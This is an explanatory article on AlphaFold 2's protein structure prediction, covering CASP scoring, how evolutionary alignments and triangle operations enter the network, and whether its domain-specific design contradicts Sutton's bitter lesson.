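# AlphaFold 2 as evidence about domain-specific design in deep learning

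## The protein structure problem and why AlphaFold 2 entered a debate about machine learning

AlphaFold 2 is a neural network that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. In 2020 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, entered it in CASP, a blind test of structure prediction. Its predictions for most of the test proteins were nearly as accurate as laboratory measurements. John Jumper, whose team built it, and Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

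Biologists value AlphaFold 2 for its predictions. Machine-learning researchers also argue about its design, because DeepMind built a good deal of knowledge about proteins into the network. Rich Sutton had warned the field against building in human knowledge in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson".

### Proteins and the archive of their structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty kinds. Biologists call each amino acid in the chain a residue, and a typical chain has a few hundred. Every residue contributes the same few atoms to the chain's backbone, but each kind has a different side chain, a group of atoms attached to the backbone. DNA fixes the order of the residues. Once the cell has assembled the chain, most proteins fold on their own into a compact shape, called the protein's structure. In the talk *Nobel Laureate John Jumper*, Jumper compares this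 to a flat-pack bookshelf that builds itself when the box opens. The structure largely determines what the protein does, such as what it binds to and which reactions it speeds up. Many drugs work by sticking to a protein and changing its behaviour, so knowing the protein's structure helps in designing them.

Measuring a protein's structure is slow and expensive. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, researchers first have to grow a regular crystal from many copies of the molecule. There is no general recipe for doing this, and Jumper mentions an ordinary paper in which crystals began to form after more than a year. Researchers then take the crystal to a synchrotron, a machine the size of a small town that produces extremely bright X-rays, and work out the positions of the atoms from the pattern the X-rays make. Jumper estimates that a structure takes a year or two of work and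 costs about $100,000.

Experimenters deposit the protein structures they determine in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive about fifty years old. It held some 140,000 structures when DeepMind built AlphaFold 2, according to Jumper in the Machine Learning Street Talk interview *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* (2026). Many entries are near-duplicates, and *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), which describes the system, gives the number of unique proteins with known structures as around 100,000. A protein's sequence is far easier to determine because it follows from the DNA, and biologists have collected billions of sequences. Jumper estimates that new sequences arrive about 3,000 times faster than new structures. Researchers training a network on this problem therefore have few labelled examples and a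 great many unlabelled ones.

Before deep learning, researchers tried to predict protein structures in two ways. Some simulated the physical forces between atoms, but this took too much computation for even moderately large proteins and needed a more accurate model of the physics than anyone had. Others used evolutionary evidence, looking for related proteins with known structures or for correlated changes across related sequences, which hint at which residues touch. Both approaches usually fell well short of experimental accuracy when no close relative had a known structure.

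### CASP and its scores

For years some groups believed they had solved the problem because they had tested their methods on structures they already knew, or had tuned them until they worked on particular proteins, according to a lecture by Jumper reported in *Folding Into Greatness* (Mihai, 2025). CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, exists to prevent this. Every two years since 1994, its organisers have gathered proteins whose structures experimenters have just solved, or are about to solve, but have not made public. They release only the sequences. Participants usually have three weeks to submit predictions, which independent assessors compare with the experimental structures. In the fourteenth round, CASP14, 97 research groups submitted more than 67,000 predictions, according to the organisers' overview, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction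 (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021).

Two scores recur in the literature on AlphaFold 2, and Mariani, Biasini and colleagues (2013), in *lDDT*, define both. The global distance test (GDT) lays the predicted structure over the true one and counts the residues that land near their proper places, taking one backbone atom, the alpha carbon, to stand for each residue. It uses four cut-offs: 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (an ångström, written Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre). For each cut-off the scoring program picks the overlay that brings the most residues within range. The score is the average of the four percentages:

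GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

The local distance difference test (lDDT) doesn't require overlaying the two structures. It uses all pairs of atoms from different residues that lie within 15 Å of each other in the true structure, and measures the percentage of these distances that the prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. The score is again the average of the four percentages. Jumper and colleagues mostly use a version restricted to alpha carbons.

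A loss of one point on GDT is not equivalent to a loss of one point on lDDT, because the two scores can penalize the same error differently. Suppose four residues lie in a straight line, 4 Å apart, and a prediction places the first three correctly but the fourth 3 Å too far along. For GDT, the best overlay at the 1 Å cut-off matches three of the four residues, or 75%. At 2 Å, sliding the whole prediction back by 1.5 Å leaves every residue 1.5 Å out, so all four count, as they do at 4 and 8 Å. GDT is therefore (75 + 100 + 100 + 100) / 4, or about 94. For lDDT, the four residues form six pairs. The three pairs that include the fourth residue are each 3 Å too long, so they fail at 0.5, 1 and 2 Å and pass at 4 Å. The lDDT score is therefore (50 + 50 + 50 + 100) / 4, or 62.5.

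GDT can also be low when lDDT is high. Many long proteins consist of several domains, compact parts that fold more or less separately. (This sense of "domain" is unrelated to "domain-specific", where a domain is a field of knowledge.) If a prediction gets the shapes of two domains right but the angle between them wrong, superimposing it on the true structure will align the larger domain but not the smaller, and GDT drops sharply. lDDT hardly changes, because few of the atom pairs within 15 Å span both domains. CASP assessors therefore split such proteins and score the parts separately. Jumper and colleagues likewise report GDT for CASP domains, and they report lDDT for whole chains from the PDB.

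A GDT above 50 usually means that the overall fold is right. A score of 100 is very unlikely because experimental structures also contain errors. Kryshtafovych and colleagues consider scores above about 90 competitive with experiment.

### AlphaFold 1 and the result of 2020

DeepMind had entered CASP once before, in 2018, with a system now known as AlphaFold 1. *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2020) describes the system, which worked in two stages. In the first, a neural network used the protein's sequence and statistics computed from related sequences to predict how far apart each pair of residues would be in the folded protein. These distances form a square table with a row and a column for every residue. Because such a table resembles an image, DeepMind used a convolutional network, similar in structure to those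 used for image recognition. The network predicted the table in patches of 64 by 64 entries, giving a probability for every range of distances at each entry.

The second stage built the structure without a neural network. The team turned the predicted distances into a function whose value is low when a candidate structure matches them, and added terms for backbone angles and colliding atoms. Gradient descent, an ordinary optimisation procedure, then adjusted the chain's backbone angles until the value stopped falling. The team repeated this from many starting points and kept the structure with the lowest value. AlphaFold 1 produced highly accurate structures for 24 of 43 hard domains, while the next best method did so for 14.

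Jumper says in the interview that the network was an "off the shelf" one from computer vision, with the protein-specific parts wrapped around it. That describes the network's layout fairly but understates the importance of the rest, since Senior and colleagues attribute the accuracy of the predicted distances to several things, including the choice of features, the training methods and the curation of the data.

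For 2020 the team started again and built a network that outputs the coordinates of the atoms directly. On the 87 CASP14 domains that Jumper and colleagues analyse, AlphaFold 2 had a median backbone error of 0.96 Å, against 2.8 Å for the next best method. This error is the root-mean-square distance between predicted and true alpha carbons, excluding the worst-fitting 5%. For comparison, a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. With side chains included, the errors were 1.5 Å and 3.5 Å. Kryshtafovych and colleagues divide the same round into 96 units and find that AlphaFold 2's models were competitive with experiment on about two thirds of them, and that another group scored higher on only four. Even for the hardest targets, the trend line for the best models ended at a GDT of about 85, up from a little above 60 two years earlier.

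By CASP14, other groups had overtaken AlphaFold 1 and publicly available servers had roughly caught up with it, so AlphaFold 2's lead was over a field that had itself improved since 2018. Its accuracy also doesn't look like luck with a small set of targets. Jumper and colleagues tested the network on 3,144 protein chains that entered the PDB after their training data ended, leaving out those with close relatives in the training set, and found a median error of 1.46 Å. They measured the error over whole chains, so a misplaced domain counted against the prediction.

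John Moult, a computational biologist and one of CASP's founders, said in 2020 that the task of predicting protein structures was "largely solved". That verdict has held up for the task CASP14 measured, but many proteins switch between several shapes as they work, and researchers still struggle to predict those shapes or how other molecules will bind to them. Moult told Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (2026), that such problems "certainly aren't fully solved yet". The organisers' 2021 overview of CASP14, which Moult co-wrote, called the problem solved for single, ordered proteins but found little progress that round on complexes of several proteins. It also noted an objection to using the term "protein folding problem" here, since AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape but not the process by which the chain folds into it.

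### Inductive bias and the bitter lesson

Any finite set of examples fits many different rules, and a learning system has to settle on one. Inductive bias is whatever makes it favour some solutions over others before it sees data. A convolutional network, for example, slides small filters across its input, which builds in the assumption that neighbouring entries are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. This assumption is good for photographs but doubtful for a table of distances between residues. If three residues touch in the folded protein but sit far apart along the chain, the three entries that describe them are scattered across the table. Jumper recalls that an intermediate version of AlphaFold 2 mixed convolutions with other operations, and that deleting the convolutions left a smaller network that was more accurate.

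A well-chosen inductive bias can substitute for training data. Rotating a protein does not change its structure, and a network with that fact built in does not have to learn it from rotated examples. *AlphaFold 2 is here* (2021), a commentary by a doctoral student in the field, makes this point about the last part of AlphaFold 2, which turns the network's internal estimates into coordinates.

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton argues from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision that general methods using increasing amounts of computation eventually outperform methods built on human knowledge. He argues that building in knowledge helps at first but later holds back progress. Sutton advises against building in even simple ideas about space or symmetries, and favours methods that can discover such things for themselves.

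AlphaFold 2 looks like a counterexample to the bitter lesson. Its designers built in ideas about space and symmetry, and it outperformed other methods by a wide margin. Jumper and colleagues hold that this "physical and geometric inductive bias" let the network learn far more efficiently from the limited data in the PDB. Jumper says that AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2 used the same training data, which would rule out a larger archive as the explanation for the improvement. He dislikes the bitter lesson as people apply it, and calls AlphaFold 2 "the opposite of that". The final model took about two weeks to train on 128 of Google's TPU v3 processor cores, which he considers within reach of a university, though he also says that most of the computation in such a project goes into ideas that fail. *AlphaFold 2 is here*, an early commentary, instead attributes the success mainly to superb engineering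 and a large budget.

One difficulty with the counterexample is that AlphaFold 2's rivals at CASP14 were specialised too. They also drew on related sequences, and many assembled their structures with methods that structural biologists had refined over decades. The contest compared several ways of using knowledge about proteins, so we can learn about specialised design from the outcome only if we ask which parts of each system contained that knowledge.

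### Four places where domain knowledge can sit

Domain-specific design can enter a learning system through its inputs, its architecture, its training procedure or its training data.

The inputs are what the network receives when it makes a prediction. A bare sequence adds almost no knowledge, while a set of related sequences carries the results of a long evolutionary history and of the search tools that found them. Architecture covers the operations inside the network and how its parts exchange information. Jumper says that his team's most important architectural changes concerned which units exchanged information and how. The training procedure includes the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) and any side tasks the network performs during training. Training data covers the examples and the choice of which to use and how often.

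AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2 compare as follows, going by the descriptions in Senior and colleagues and in Jumper and colleagues.

| Place | AlphaFold 1 | AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The sequence, with statistics computed from related sequences | The sequence, the related sequences themselves, and known structures of a few relatives where available |
| Architecture | An image-style network, followed by a separate stage with a geometric model of the chain and a penalty for colliding atoms | Operations arranged around triangles of residues, and a final part that tracks the position and orientation of each residue |
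| Training procedure | Side predictions such as backbone angles; training on patches of the distance table | An error measured from the standpoint of each residue in turn; a late penalty for impossible bonds; an exercise in filling in hidden residues |
| Training data | Structures from the PDB | Structures from the PDB, sampled so that large protein families do not dominate, and confident predictions by an earlier version of the network |

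AlphaFold 2 has more built-in protein knowledge than AlphaFold 1 in some respects, but not in all. AlphaFold 1 was given hand-designed statistics on the correlations between positions. AlphaFold 2 is given the sequences and has to learn which correlations matter, with an architecture suited to finding them. Jumper also points to facts that the team knew but chose not to supply, such as the distance between certain neighbouring atoms along the chain, which is about 1.3 Å in every protein and which the network would learn from the data anyway.

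Some items could go in more than one row. A known structure is training data when the network learns from it, and an input when the network receives it as a guide to a related protein. The predicted structures in the bottom row come from self-distillation, a technique that resembles one from outside biology and assumes nothing about proteins, but the network that produced them is full of protein-specific parts. A plain network trained on AlphaFold 2's predictions may therefore have no knowledge of proteins in its architecture but a good deal in its training data.

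## How evolutionary data enter the network

Besides the protein's own sequence, AlphaFold 2's main input is a multiple sequence alignment (MSA). This is a table of sequences of related proteins from many organisms, in which each column is one position in the chain. Related proteins usually have similar structures even when their sequences differ greatly, and the differences between the sequences give clues to which residues touch.

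### Co-evolution

Lysine (K) has a positive charge and glutamic acid (E) a negative one, so a K and an E that touch attract each other and help hold the protein together. If a mutation turns the K into an E, the two residues repel each other and the protein becomes less stable. A second mutation, from E to K at the other position, restores the attraction. *Direct-coupling analysis of residue co-evolution captures native contacts across many protein families* (Morcos, Pagnani and colleagues, 2011) states the general hypothesis that when a mutation at one of two touching positions destabilises the protein, a compensating mutation tends to evolve at the other, a process biologists call co-evolution.

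Suppose a search finds eight related sequences, and three columns of the alignment read as follows.

| Sequence | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K | E | L |
| 2 | K | E | V |
| 3 | K | E | L |
| 4 | K | E | V |
| 5 | E | K | L |
| 6 | E | K | V |
| 7 | E | K | L |
| 8 | E | K | V |

Columns 1 and 2 always have opposite charges. A standard measure of how strongly two columns depend on each other is their mutual information. It compares f(a, b), the share of sequences with amino acid a in one column and b in the other, with f(a) f(b), the share to expect if the columns were independent:

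MI = Σ f(a, b) log₂ [ f(a, b) / (f(a) f(b)) ]

The combinations K–E and E–K each make up half of the sequences, whereas each would make up a quarter if the columns were independent. The mutual information of columns 1 and 2 is therefore ½ log₂ 2 + ½ log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Knowing the amino acid in column 1 tells us which of two equally likely amino acids is in column 2. The L and V in column 3 occur equally often with K and with E, so column 3 has no mutual information with either of the others. A column with the same amino acid in every sequence also has no mutual information with any other column, even if its residue touches several others.

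Eight sequences are too few to be conclusive. If sequences 1 to 4 descend from one ancestor and sequences 5 to 8 from another, two chance differences between those ancestors would explain the pattern. Burger and van Nimwegen (2010), in *Disentangling Direct from Indirect Co-Evolution of Residues in Protein Alignments*, give shared ancestry as one reason why mutual information predicts contacts poorly. In their collection of protein families, most pairs of positions with high mutual information were far apart in the structure.

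Correlations also spread along chains of contacts. Suppose residue A touches B and B touches C, but A and C are far apart. Each position has a positive or a negative charge, equally often. A and B have opposite charges in 90% of sequences, and so do B and C. If C depends on A only through B, then A and C have the same charge in 82% of sequences (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and their mutual information is 0.32 bits. Suppose two other residues, X and Y, do touch, but have opposite charges in only 75% of sequences. Their mutual information is 0.19 bits, so a ranking by mutual information puts the false contact A–C above the true contact X–Y. Burger and van Nimwegen found that such chains are very common in real proteins and account for a large fraction of the correlations between distant residues.

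Direct-coupling analysis, which Morcos and colleagues developed further, accounts for chains of correlation by fitting a single statistical model to all the columns together. The model has a separate set of couplings for each pair of positions, fitted so that together they reproduce the observed pair frequencies. Strong A–B and B–C couplings already explain the correlation between A and C, so the fitted coupling between A and C can be weak or absent. In one family of bacterial proteins, 19 of the 20 pairs with the strongest direct coupling were true contacts (within 8 Å), compared with 13 of the top 20 by mutual information. Across 131 families, the average for direct coupling was 84%. But Morcos and colleagues chose these families for their size, and each had more than 1,000 sequences after a correction for near-duplicates.

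Some of the apparent mistakes had a biological explanation. In a protein that assembles into a ring of seven copies, three of the top 20 pairs were more than 10 Å apart within a single copy but within 5 Å across the boundary between neighbouring copies. In another family, all of the top 20 pairs were in contact in one member's structure, but seven of them were far apart in another member, which experimenters had observed in a different shape. An alignment therefore mixes evidence about the single chain with evidence about complexes and alternative shapes, and a fixed rule that treats strong coupling as contact cannot separate them.

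### From precomputed statistics to raw sequences

AlphaFold 1 depended on a calculation of this kind. For each protein, Senior and colleagues fitted a Potts model, the type of model that underlies direct-coupling analysis, to the alignment. They gave the neural network 484 coupling parameters for every pair of residues, one for each of the 22 × 22 combinations of symbols. Earlier software had reduced these parameters to a single number per pair. AlphaFold 1 received that number too, along with profiles, which list how often each amino acid occurs in each column of the alignment.

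The network could thus learn how to interpret the couplings, but it did not receive the sequences they were computed from. A Potts model describes an alignment only through single positions and pairs, so it discards any pattern that requires three or more positions to express. It is also fitted from scratch for each protein, without using what other families have in common.

Jumper recounts in *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction*, the slides for his Nobel lecture, that the team then worked for a while on prediction without any evolutionary information, to find out how to build physics into the network. This forced the team to throw away its highly tuned systems. When it returned to evolutionary data, it started over with networks that took the alignment directly as input.

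### Building the input

AlphaFold 2 still relies on conventional software, the search programs jackhmmer and HHblits, to find related protein sequences. Both programs describe a protein family by the amino acids found at each position, which lets them recognise relatives that a letter-by-letter comparison would miss. They also align the sequences they find, marking missing residues with gaps. DeepMind tuned the searches to miss as few relatives as possible, accepting some spurious matches. The training alignments also contained spurious matches, so the network could have learned to handle them.

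The searches cover four databases. UniRef90 and Uniclust30 are condensed versions of UniProt, the main public catalogue of proteins. MGnify holds metagenomic sequences, which researchers obtain by sequencing all the DNA in a sample of material such as soil or seawater, without growing or identifying the organisms. The custom-made Big Fantastic Database (BFD) combines reference and metagenomic sources and groups 2.2 billion sequences into about 66 million families.

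A large alignment would be too large for the main part of the network to process, so the software groups similar sequences into clusters and keeps one representative of each. *The Annotated AlphaFold2* (Hayduk, 2026), a walkthrough with a working reimplementation, gives 128 clusters as the default, plus 1,024 further sequences that go through a smaller, less compute-intensive side network. For each position in each representative, the input is 49 numbers that encode the amino acid or gap, the average composition of the cluster at that position, and any residues the alignment left out. A learned linear layer turns these numbers into a longer vector. The resulting table, with a vector for every position in every sequence, is the MSA representation.

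AlphaFold 2 still uses some hand-designed statistics, such as the cluster averages. Each average describes a single column, though, and nothing in the input measures how two columns vary together. The network's other table, the pair representation, holds a vector for every pair of residues, and it initially lacks this information too. Its starting values come from the target protein's own amino acids and from how far apart the two residues are along the chain.

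When the PDB contains structures of related proteins, AlphaFold 2 can use up to four as templates. The network turns their geometry into vectors and adds these to the pair representation. AlQuraishi (2021) highlights in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* that it also appends their backbone and side-chain angles to the MSA representation as extra rows. Templates are the most direct help the system can get, since they are experimentally determined structures of similar proteins. AlphaFold 1 used no templates. Hayduk estimates that they add only a point or two of accuracy on average when the alignment is deep, and DeepMind trained some of its five final models without them.

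### Attention along rows and columns

The two tables then pass through the Evoformer, a stack of 48 blocks that forms the main part of the network. Each block updates the MSA representation and then the pair representation.

The MSA updates use attention, the operation behind modern language models. For each entry in the table, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The better one entry's query matches another's key, the more of the other's value goes into the first entry's update. In row attention, the entries belong to the same sequence, so a residue can draw on any other residue of its own protein. For sequence s, the weight that position i gives to position j is

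w(s, i, j) = softmaxⱼ [ q(s, i) · k(s, j) / √c + b(i, j) ]

where q and k are the query and key, c is their length, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The network calculates the last term, b(i, j), from the pair representation. In column attention, the entries belong to the same position in different sequences, and there is no such term. Column attention lets the network compare a residue with its counterparts in other organisms.

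Splitting attention this way saves a great deal of computation. A table of 128 sequences and 256 residues has 32,768 entries, and attention between all of them would involve about 1.07 billion pairs. Attention along the rows and then the columns involves about 12.6 million. Jumper values the split for a different reason. He sees alternating between work within a sequence and work across sequences as a match for the scientific problem, and he credits this match for the new networks being "almost immediately better" than the team's earlier work. Someone with no knowledge of proteins might well have split a large table the same way, so biological reasoning and ordinary engineering lead to the same design here.

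### From the alignment to pairs of residues, and back

After the attention steps, the network has to turn a table of sequences into information about pairs of residues. It does this with an outer product. From each entry of the MSA representation the network computes two shorter vectors, u and v. For residues i and j, it multiplies every component of u at position i by every component of v at position j, and averages the resulting grid over the N sequences:

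O(i, j) = (1/N) Σₛ u(s, i) ⊗ v(s, j)

Ahn and Kim's lecture notes, *AlphaFold* (2026), describe vectors of 32 numbers, so each grid has 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries. A final linear layer compresses each grid to 128 numbers, which the network adds to the pair representation.

The eight sequences above show how this captures co-evolution. Suppose the vector for K is (1, 0) and the vector for E is (0, 1). For columns 1 and 2, the averaged grid is

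| | K in column 2 | E in column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **K in column 1** | 0 | 0.5 |
| **E in column 1** | 0.5 | 0 |

These entries are the pair frequencies f(a, b) used to calculate mutual information, and they are also the starting point for direct-coupling analysis. If the two columns were independent, every entry would be 0.25. Training determines what the real vectors represent, so they are not fixed codes for amino acids. They might encode charge or size, for example, and after row attention they can also reflect the rest of the sequence.

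The outer product is the step that directly compares two columns across all the sequences. Ahn and Kim write that co-evolution becomes explicit in column attention, but that seems wrong, since column attention handles one position at a time and can detect a link between two positions only if row attention has already mixed them.

An average of this kind still picks up indirect chains, so A–C will look correlated along with A–B and B–C. Telling them apart requires comparing all three pairs, which the later operations in each block can do because they work on three residues at a time. Jumper and colleagues point out that the network applies the outer product in every block, whereas earlier work applied it once. This allows the network to improve its estimate repeatedly.

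Information returns from the pair representation to the alignment through the term b(i, j) in row attention. If the pair representation indicates that residues i and j are close, the network can raise b(i, j), and the two positions will exchange more information in the next block. Raising b(i, j) by 2 multiplies the weight on j by about seven relative to the other positions. The same b(i, j) applies to every sequence in the alignment, which builds in the biological assumption that related proteins have the same contacts.

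AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who reviewed the paper before publication, had expected a heavier mechanism in this direction. He sees a general principle in how DeepMind used knowledge about proteins to decide which parts of the network should exchange information easily. Other groups, including his own, had been trying to impose that knowledge as mathematical constraints. DeepMind's network can still learn that a given connection is useless.

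### Predicting hidden residues

The architecture lets the network detect co-evolution, and one of the training tasks rewards it for doing so. DeepMind hid some entries of the alignment at random, or replaced them with other amino acids, and trained the network to predict the originals from the final MSA representation. The technique comes from BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words.

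Suppose the hidden entry is the E in column 2 of sequence 1. The penalty for a prediction is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct amino acid. If the network has learned only that K and E are equally common in column 2, its best prediction gives each a probability of ½, for a penalty of 1 bit. If it has also learned that columns 1 and 2 have opposite charges, it can use the K in column 1 to predict E with certainty, for a penalty of zero. This reduction of 1 bit equals the mutual information of the two columns. In general, mutual information is the average amount by which knowing one column can reduce the penalty for predicting another.

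The network can also reduce the penalty by combining several columns or copying from a close relative in the alignment. Jumper and colleagues write that the masking task encourages the network to interpret both family relationships and correlated changes "without hardcoding a particular correlation statistic". In his lecture slides, Jumper calls it a generalisation of co-evolution. The network learned this task and structure prediction at the same time, from the same examples. DeepMind's ablations include versions retrained without the masking task and without the raw alignment.

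AlphaFold 2 replaced AlphaFold 1's precomputed couplings with learned features, a change in line with the bitter lesson. But supplying an alignment at all relies on the biological knowledge that related proteins share a structure and that particular residues in one correspond to particular residues in another. A network given the same billions of sequences as unsorted text would have to learn both facts from the data.

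### How accuracy depends on the alignment

Jumper and colleagues measured how AlphaFold 2's accuracy varies with the depth of the alignment, meaning the number of sequences that cover a typical position after a correction for near-duplicates. Accuracy falls substantially when the depth is below about 30 sequences and improves little beyond about 100. They suggest that the network needs the alignment to find roughly the right structure early on, but depends on it much less to refine that structure. Morcos and colleagues needed about 250 sequences, with a similar correction, before the top-ranked pairs were nearly all contacts in the two families they tested. AlphaFold 2 seems to make better use of a small alignment, as expected of a network that has learned from many families, although the two studies measured different kinds of success.

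The depth measurements compare different proteins, and proteins with few known relatives may be harder to predict for other reasons. A second experiment avoids this problem. DeepMind re-ran the CASP14 proteins through the same trained networks, but left out some of the databases when building the alignments.

| Databases removed | Average loss (GDT) |
|---|---|
| BFD | 0.4 |
| MGnify | 0.7 |
| BFD and MGnify | 6.1 |

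The two databases largely substitute for each other, which is why removing both lowers accuracy by far more than the sum of the separate losses. The averages also obscure how uneven the effect was. Most proteins' scores hardly changed, while a few changed by more than 20 points. In a set of 87 domains, a single domain that loses 35 points lowers the average by 0.4, so even the small losses in the table may be serious for one or two proteins. This fits the threshold at about 30 sequences, since a protein with thousands of related sequences can lose most of them with little effect, but one with 40 cannot. Because DeepMind did not retrain the networks, the figures show how much this system relies on its alignments, not how well a network designed to work without them could do. Later models do work without alignments.

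The automatic search was not enough for one CASP14 protein, ORF8, which comes from the virus that causes COVID-19 and evolves rapidly. In *AlphaFold 2*, their presentation to the CASP14 meeting, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2020) report that they added five sequences to its alignment by hand and tried additional models until one gave a confident prediction, which scored 87 GDT. They also report that the network is "still pretty accurate" when it receives only a profile, which contains the frequencies of amino acids in each column but not how columns vary together. They give no figure, but the remark implies that AlphaFold 2 uses information in an alignment beyond co-evolution.

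The database experiment also qualifies Jumper's statement that AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2 used the same training data. This is roughly true of the structures, but AlphaFold 1 built its alignments from Uniclust30 and an older general collection, without BFD or MGnify. AlphaFold 2 scores about six points lower when it uses neither of those two databases. Some of the progress between 2018 and 2020 may therefore have come from a larger supply of sequences. That supply is a weaker explanation for AlphaFold 2's lead over its rivals at CASP14, because several of the other teams used BFD too.

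## How the network reasons about pairs and triangles of residues

The outer product gives AlphaFold 2 a separate estimate for each pair of residues. These estimates have to agree with one another, because all the residues share the same three-dimensional space. Four of the nine operations in each Evoformer block help make them agree by comparing pairs that form the sides of a triangle.

### The pair representation

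The pair representation is a table with a row and a column for every residue. The entry in row i and column j is a vector of 128 numbers that describes how residue j relates to residue i. Row j, column i holds a separate vector because the relation can differ in the two directions. For example, i's side chain may point towards j while j's side chain points away from i. Jumper and colleagues describe the table as a graph in which the residues are points and each entry is an arrow between two points.

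The table's starting values include how far apart the two residues are along the chain. Hayduk shows that the network caps this separation at 32 positions, so a pair 40 positions apart starts with the same separation value as a pair 400 apart. Training then leads the network to add spatial information to the table. Jumper mentions in the Machine Learning Street Talk interview that one side task is to predict from the table which of several ranges the distance between each pair of residues falls into.

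Studies of similar networks find that the table does become mostly geometric. *Two Stages of Folding* (2026) examined ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1, three later networks with a pair representation, and found that early blocks fill the representation with biochemical information from the sequence, while late blocks build up distances and contacts. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) broke ESMFold's internal vectors into simpler features, used a language model to interpret those features, and classed 91% of the pair representation as geometric.

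### Why the distances have to agree

Suppose residue i is 4 Å from residue m, and m is 5 Å from residue j. The distance from i to j is greatest when m lies on the straight line between them, which makes it 9 Å. It is smallest when i and j lie in the same direction from m, which makes it 1 Å. In general, the triangle inequality requires that

|d(i, m) − d(m, j)| ≤ d(i, j) ≤ d(i, m) + d(m, j)

If the network's estimate for i and j is 20 Å, at least one of the three estimates must be wrong. The inequality doesn't show which estimate is wrong, but other triangles that share a side with it may.

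A chain of 384 residues has 73,536 distances between residues, but 1,146 numbers are enough to fix its shape: three coordinates for each residue, minus six for the position and orientation of the whole chain. The distances are therefore highly redundant, so a network can check them against each other and use better estimates to correct poor ones.

Distances between residues can satisfy every triangle inequality and still not fit any three-dimensional structure. For example, five residues that are each exactly 6 Å from the other four would satisfy them all, but in three dimensions at most four points can be equally far from one another. Jumper and colleagues accordingly cite the triangle inequality as one of many constraints, and as the inspiration for their design.

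### Triangle multiplication

The first of the two triangle operations is the triangle multiplicative update. To revise the entry for i and j, it goes through every possible third residue m and combines the two entries that link m to i and j. It has two forms, which differ in the direction of the arrows:

Outgoing: z(i, j) ← z(i, j) + g(i, j) ⊙ Linear[ Σₘ a(i, m) ⊙ a′(j, m) ]

Incoming: z(i, j) ← z(i, j) + g(i, j) ⊙ Linear[ Σₘ a(m, i) ⊙ a′(m, j) ]

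Here z is the pair representation, and ⊙ means multiplying two vectors number by number. The calculation for the outgoing form runs as follows.

1. From every entry of the table, the network computes two new vectors, a and a′, using different learned weights.
2. For each third residue m, it multiplies a(i, m) by a′(j, m).
3. It adds up the products over all m and passes the total through a learned linear layer.
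4. It multiplies the result by a gate g(i, j), whose values lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the current entry for i and j, and adds the result to that entry.

The outgoing form compares row i of the table with row j, and the incoming form compares column i with column j.

A simple example shows how multiplication can apply the triangle inequality. Suppose that training has made one of the numbers in a equal to 1 when two residues are at most 4 Å apart and 0 otherwise, and that the corresponding number in a′ does the same for 5 Å. With three candidates for m, the calculation might be:

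| Third residue | Distance to i | Distance to j | a | a′ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m₁ | 3.8 Å | 4.8 Å | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| m₂ | 3.8 Å | 10.0 Å | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| m₃ | 9.0 Å | 4.5 Å | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The sum is 1, so one residue's position puts i and j within 9 Å of each other. Another number in the vectors could provide a lower bound on their distance. If it were 1 in a for distances up to 4 Å, and 1 in a′ for distances of at least 12 Å, a positive sum would mean that i and j are at least 8 Å apart. Training determines what the numbers in the trained network represent, and they can take intermediate values, so weak evidence from many third residues adds up.

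The same operation can help the network handle indirect correlations in the alignment, where A and C look correlated only because both touch B. The update to the A–C entry includes a product of the A–B and C–B entries, so the network can learn to discount an A–C correlation that their contacts with B would explain.

### Triangle attention

Triangle attention also revises the entry for i and j by looking at third residues, but it gives them unequal weights. In the version that Hayduk calls starting-node attention, the entry for i and j draws on the other entries in row i, all of which describe pairs that start at i. The weight on the entry for i and m is

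w(i, j, m) = softmaxₘ [ q(i, j) · k(i, m) / √c + b(j, m) ]

and the update is

z(i, j) ← z(i, j) + Linear[ g(i, j) ⊙ Σₘ w(i, j, m) v(i, m) ]

The symbols mean the same as in the row attention over the alignment, and v is the value. The difference is the bias b(j, m), a number that the network computes from the entry for j and m, the third side of the triangle. Ending-node attention works the same way on pairs that end at j, with keys k(m, j), values v(m, j) and a bias b(m, i).

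Without the bias, this would be ordinary attention along the rows and columns of a table. The bias is probably useful because the distance from i to m limits the distance from i to j more tightly when m is close to j. For example, if i is 15 Å from m and m is 4 Å from j, then i and j must be between 11 and 19 Å apart. If m is instead 30 Å from j, the range widens to between 15 and 45 Å, and the entry for i and m is much less informative. A network that has learned to raise b(j, m) when j and m are close will therefore give the most weight to the most informative entries.

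Jumper and colleagues developed the multiplicative update as a replacement for triangle attention that was more symmetric and needed less computation. They found that networks with only one of the two operations could produce highly accurate structures, but networks with both were more accurate.

### The cost of triangles

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 mostly on fragments of up to 256 residues, and later on fragments of up to 384. A chain of 384 residues has 384² = 147,456 entries in its pair representation. Each triangle operation combines every entry with 384 third residues, which makes 384³, or about 57 million, triples. For each triple, the multiplicative update multiplies vectors of 128 numbers, so one update takes about 7.2 billion multiplications. Each of the 48 blocks has four triangle operations, and the network processes a protein up to four times, feeding its output back in as input.

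Doubling the length of a chain multiplies the number of pairs by four and the number of triples by eight. The longest protein that Jumper and colleagues show has 2,180 residues. It therefore has about 10 billion triples, 183 times as many as a chain of 384 residues.

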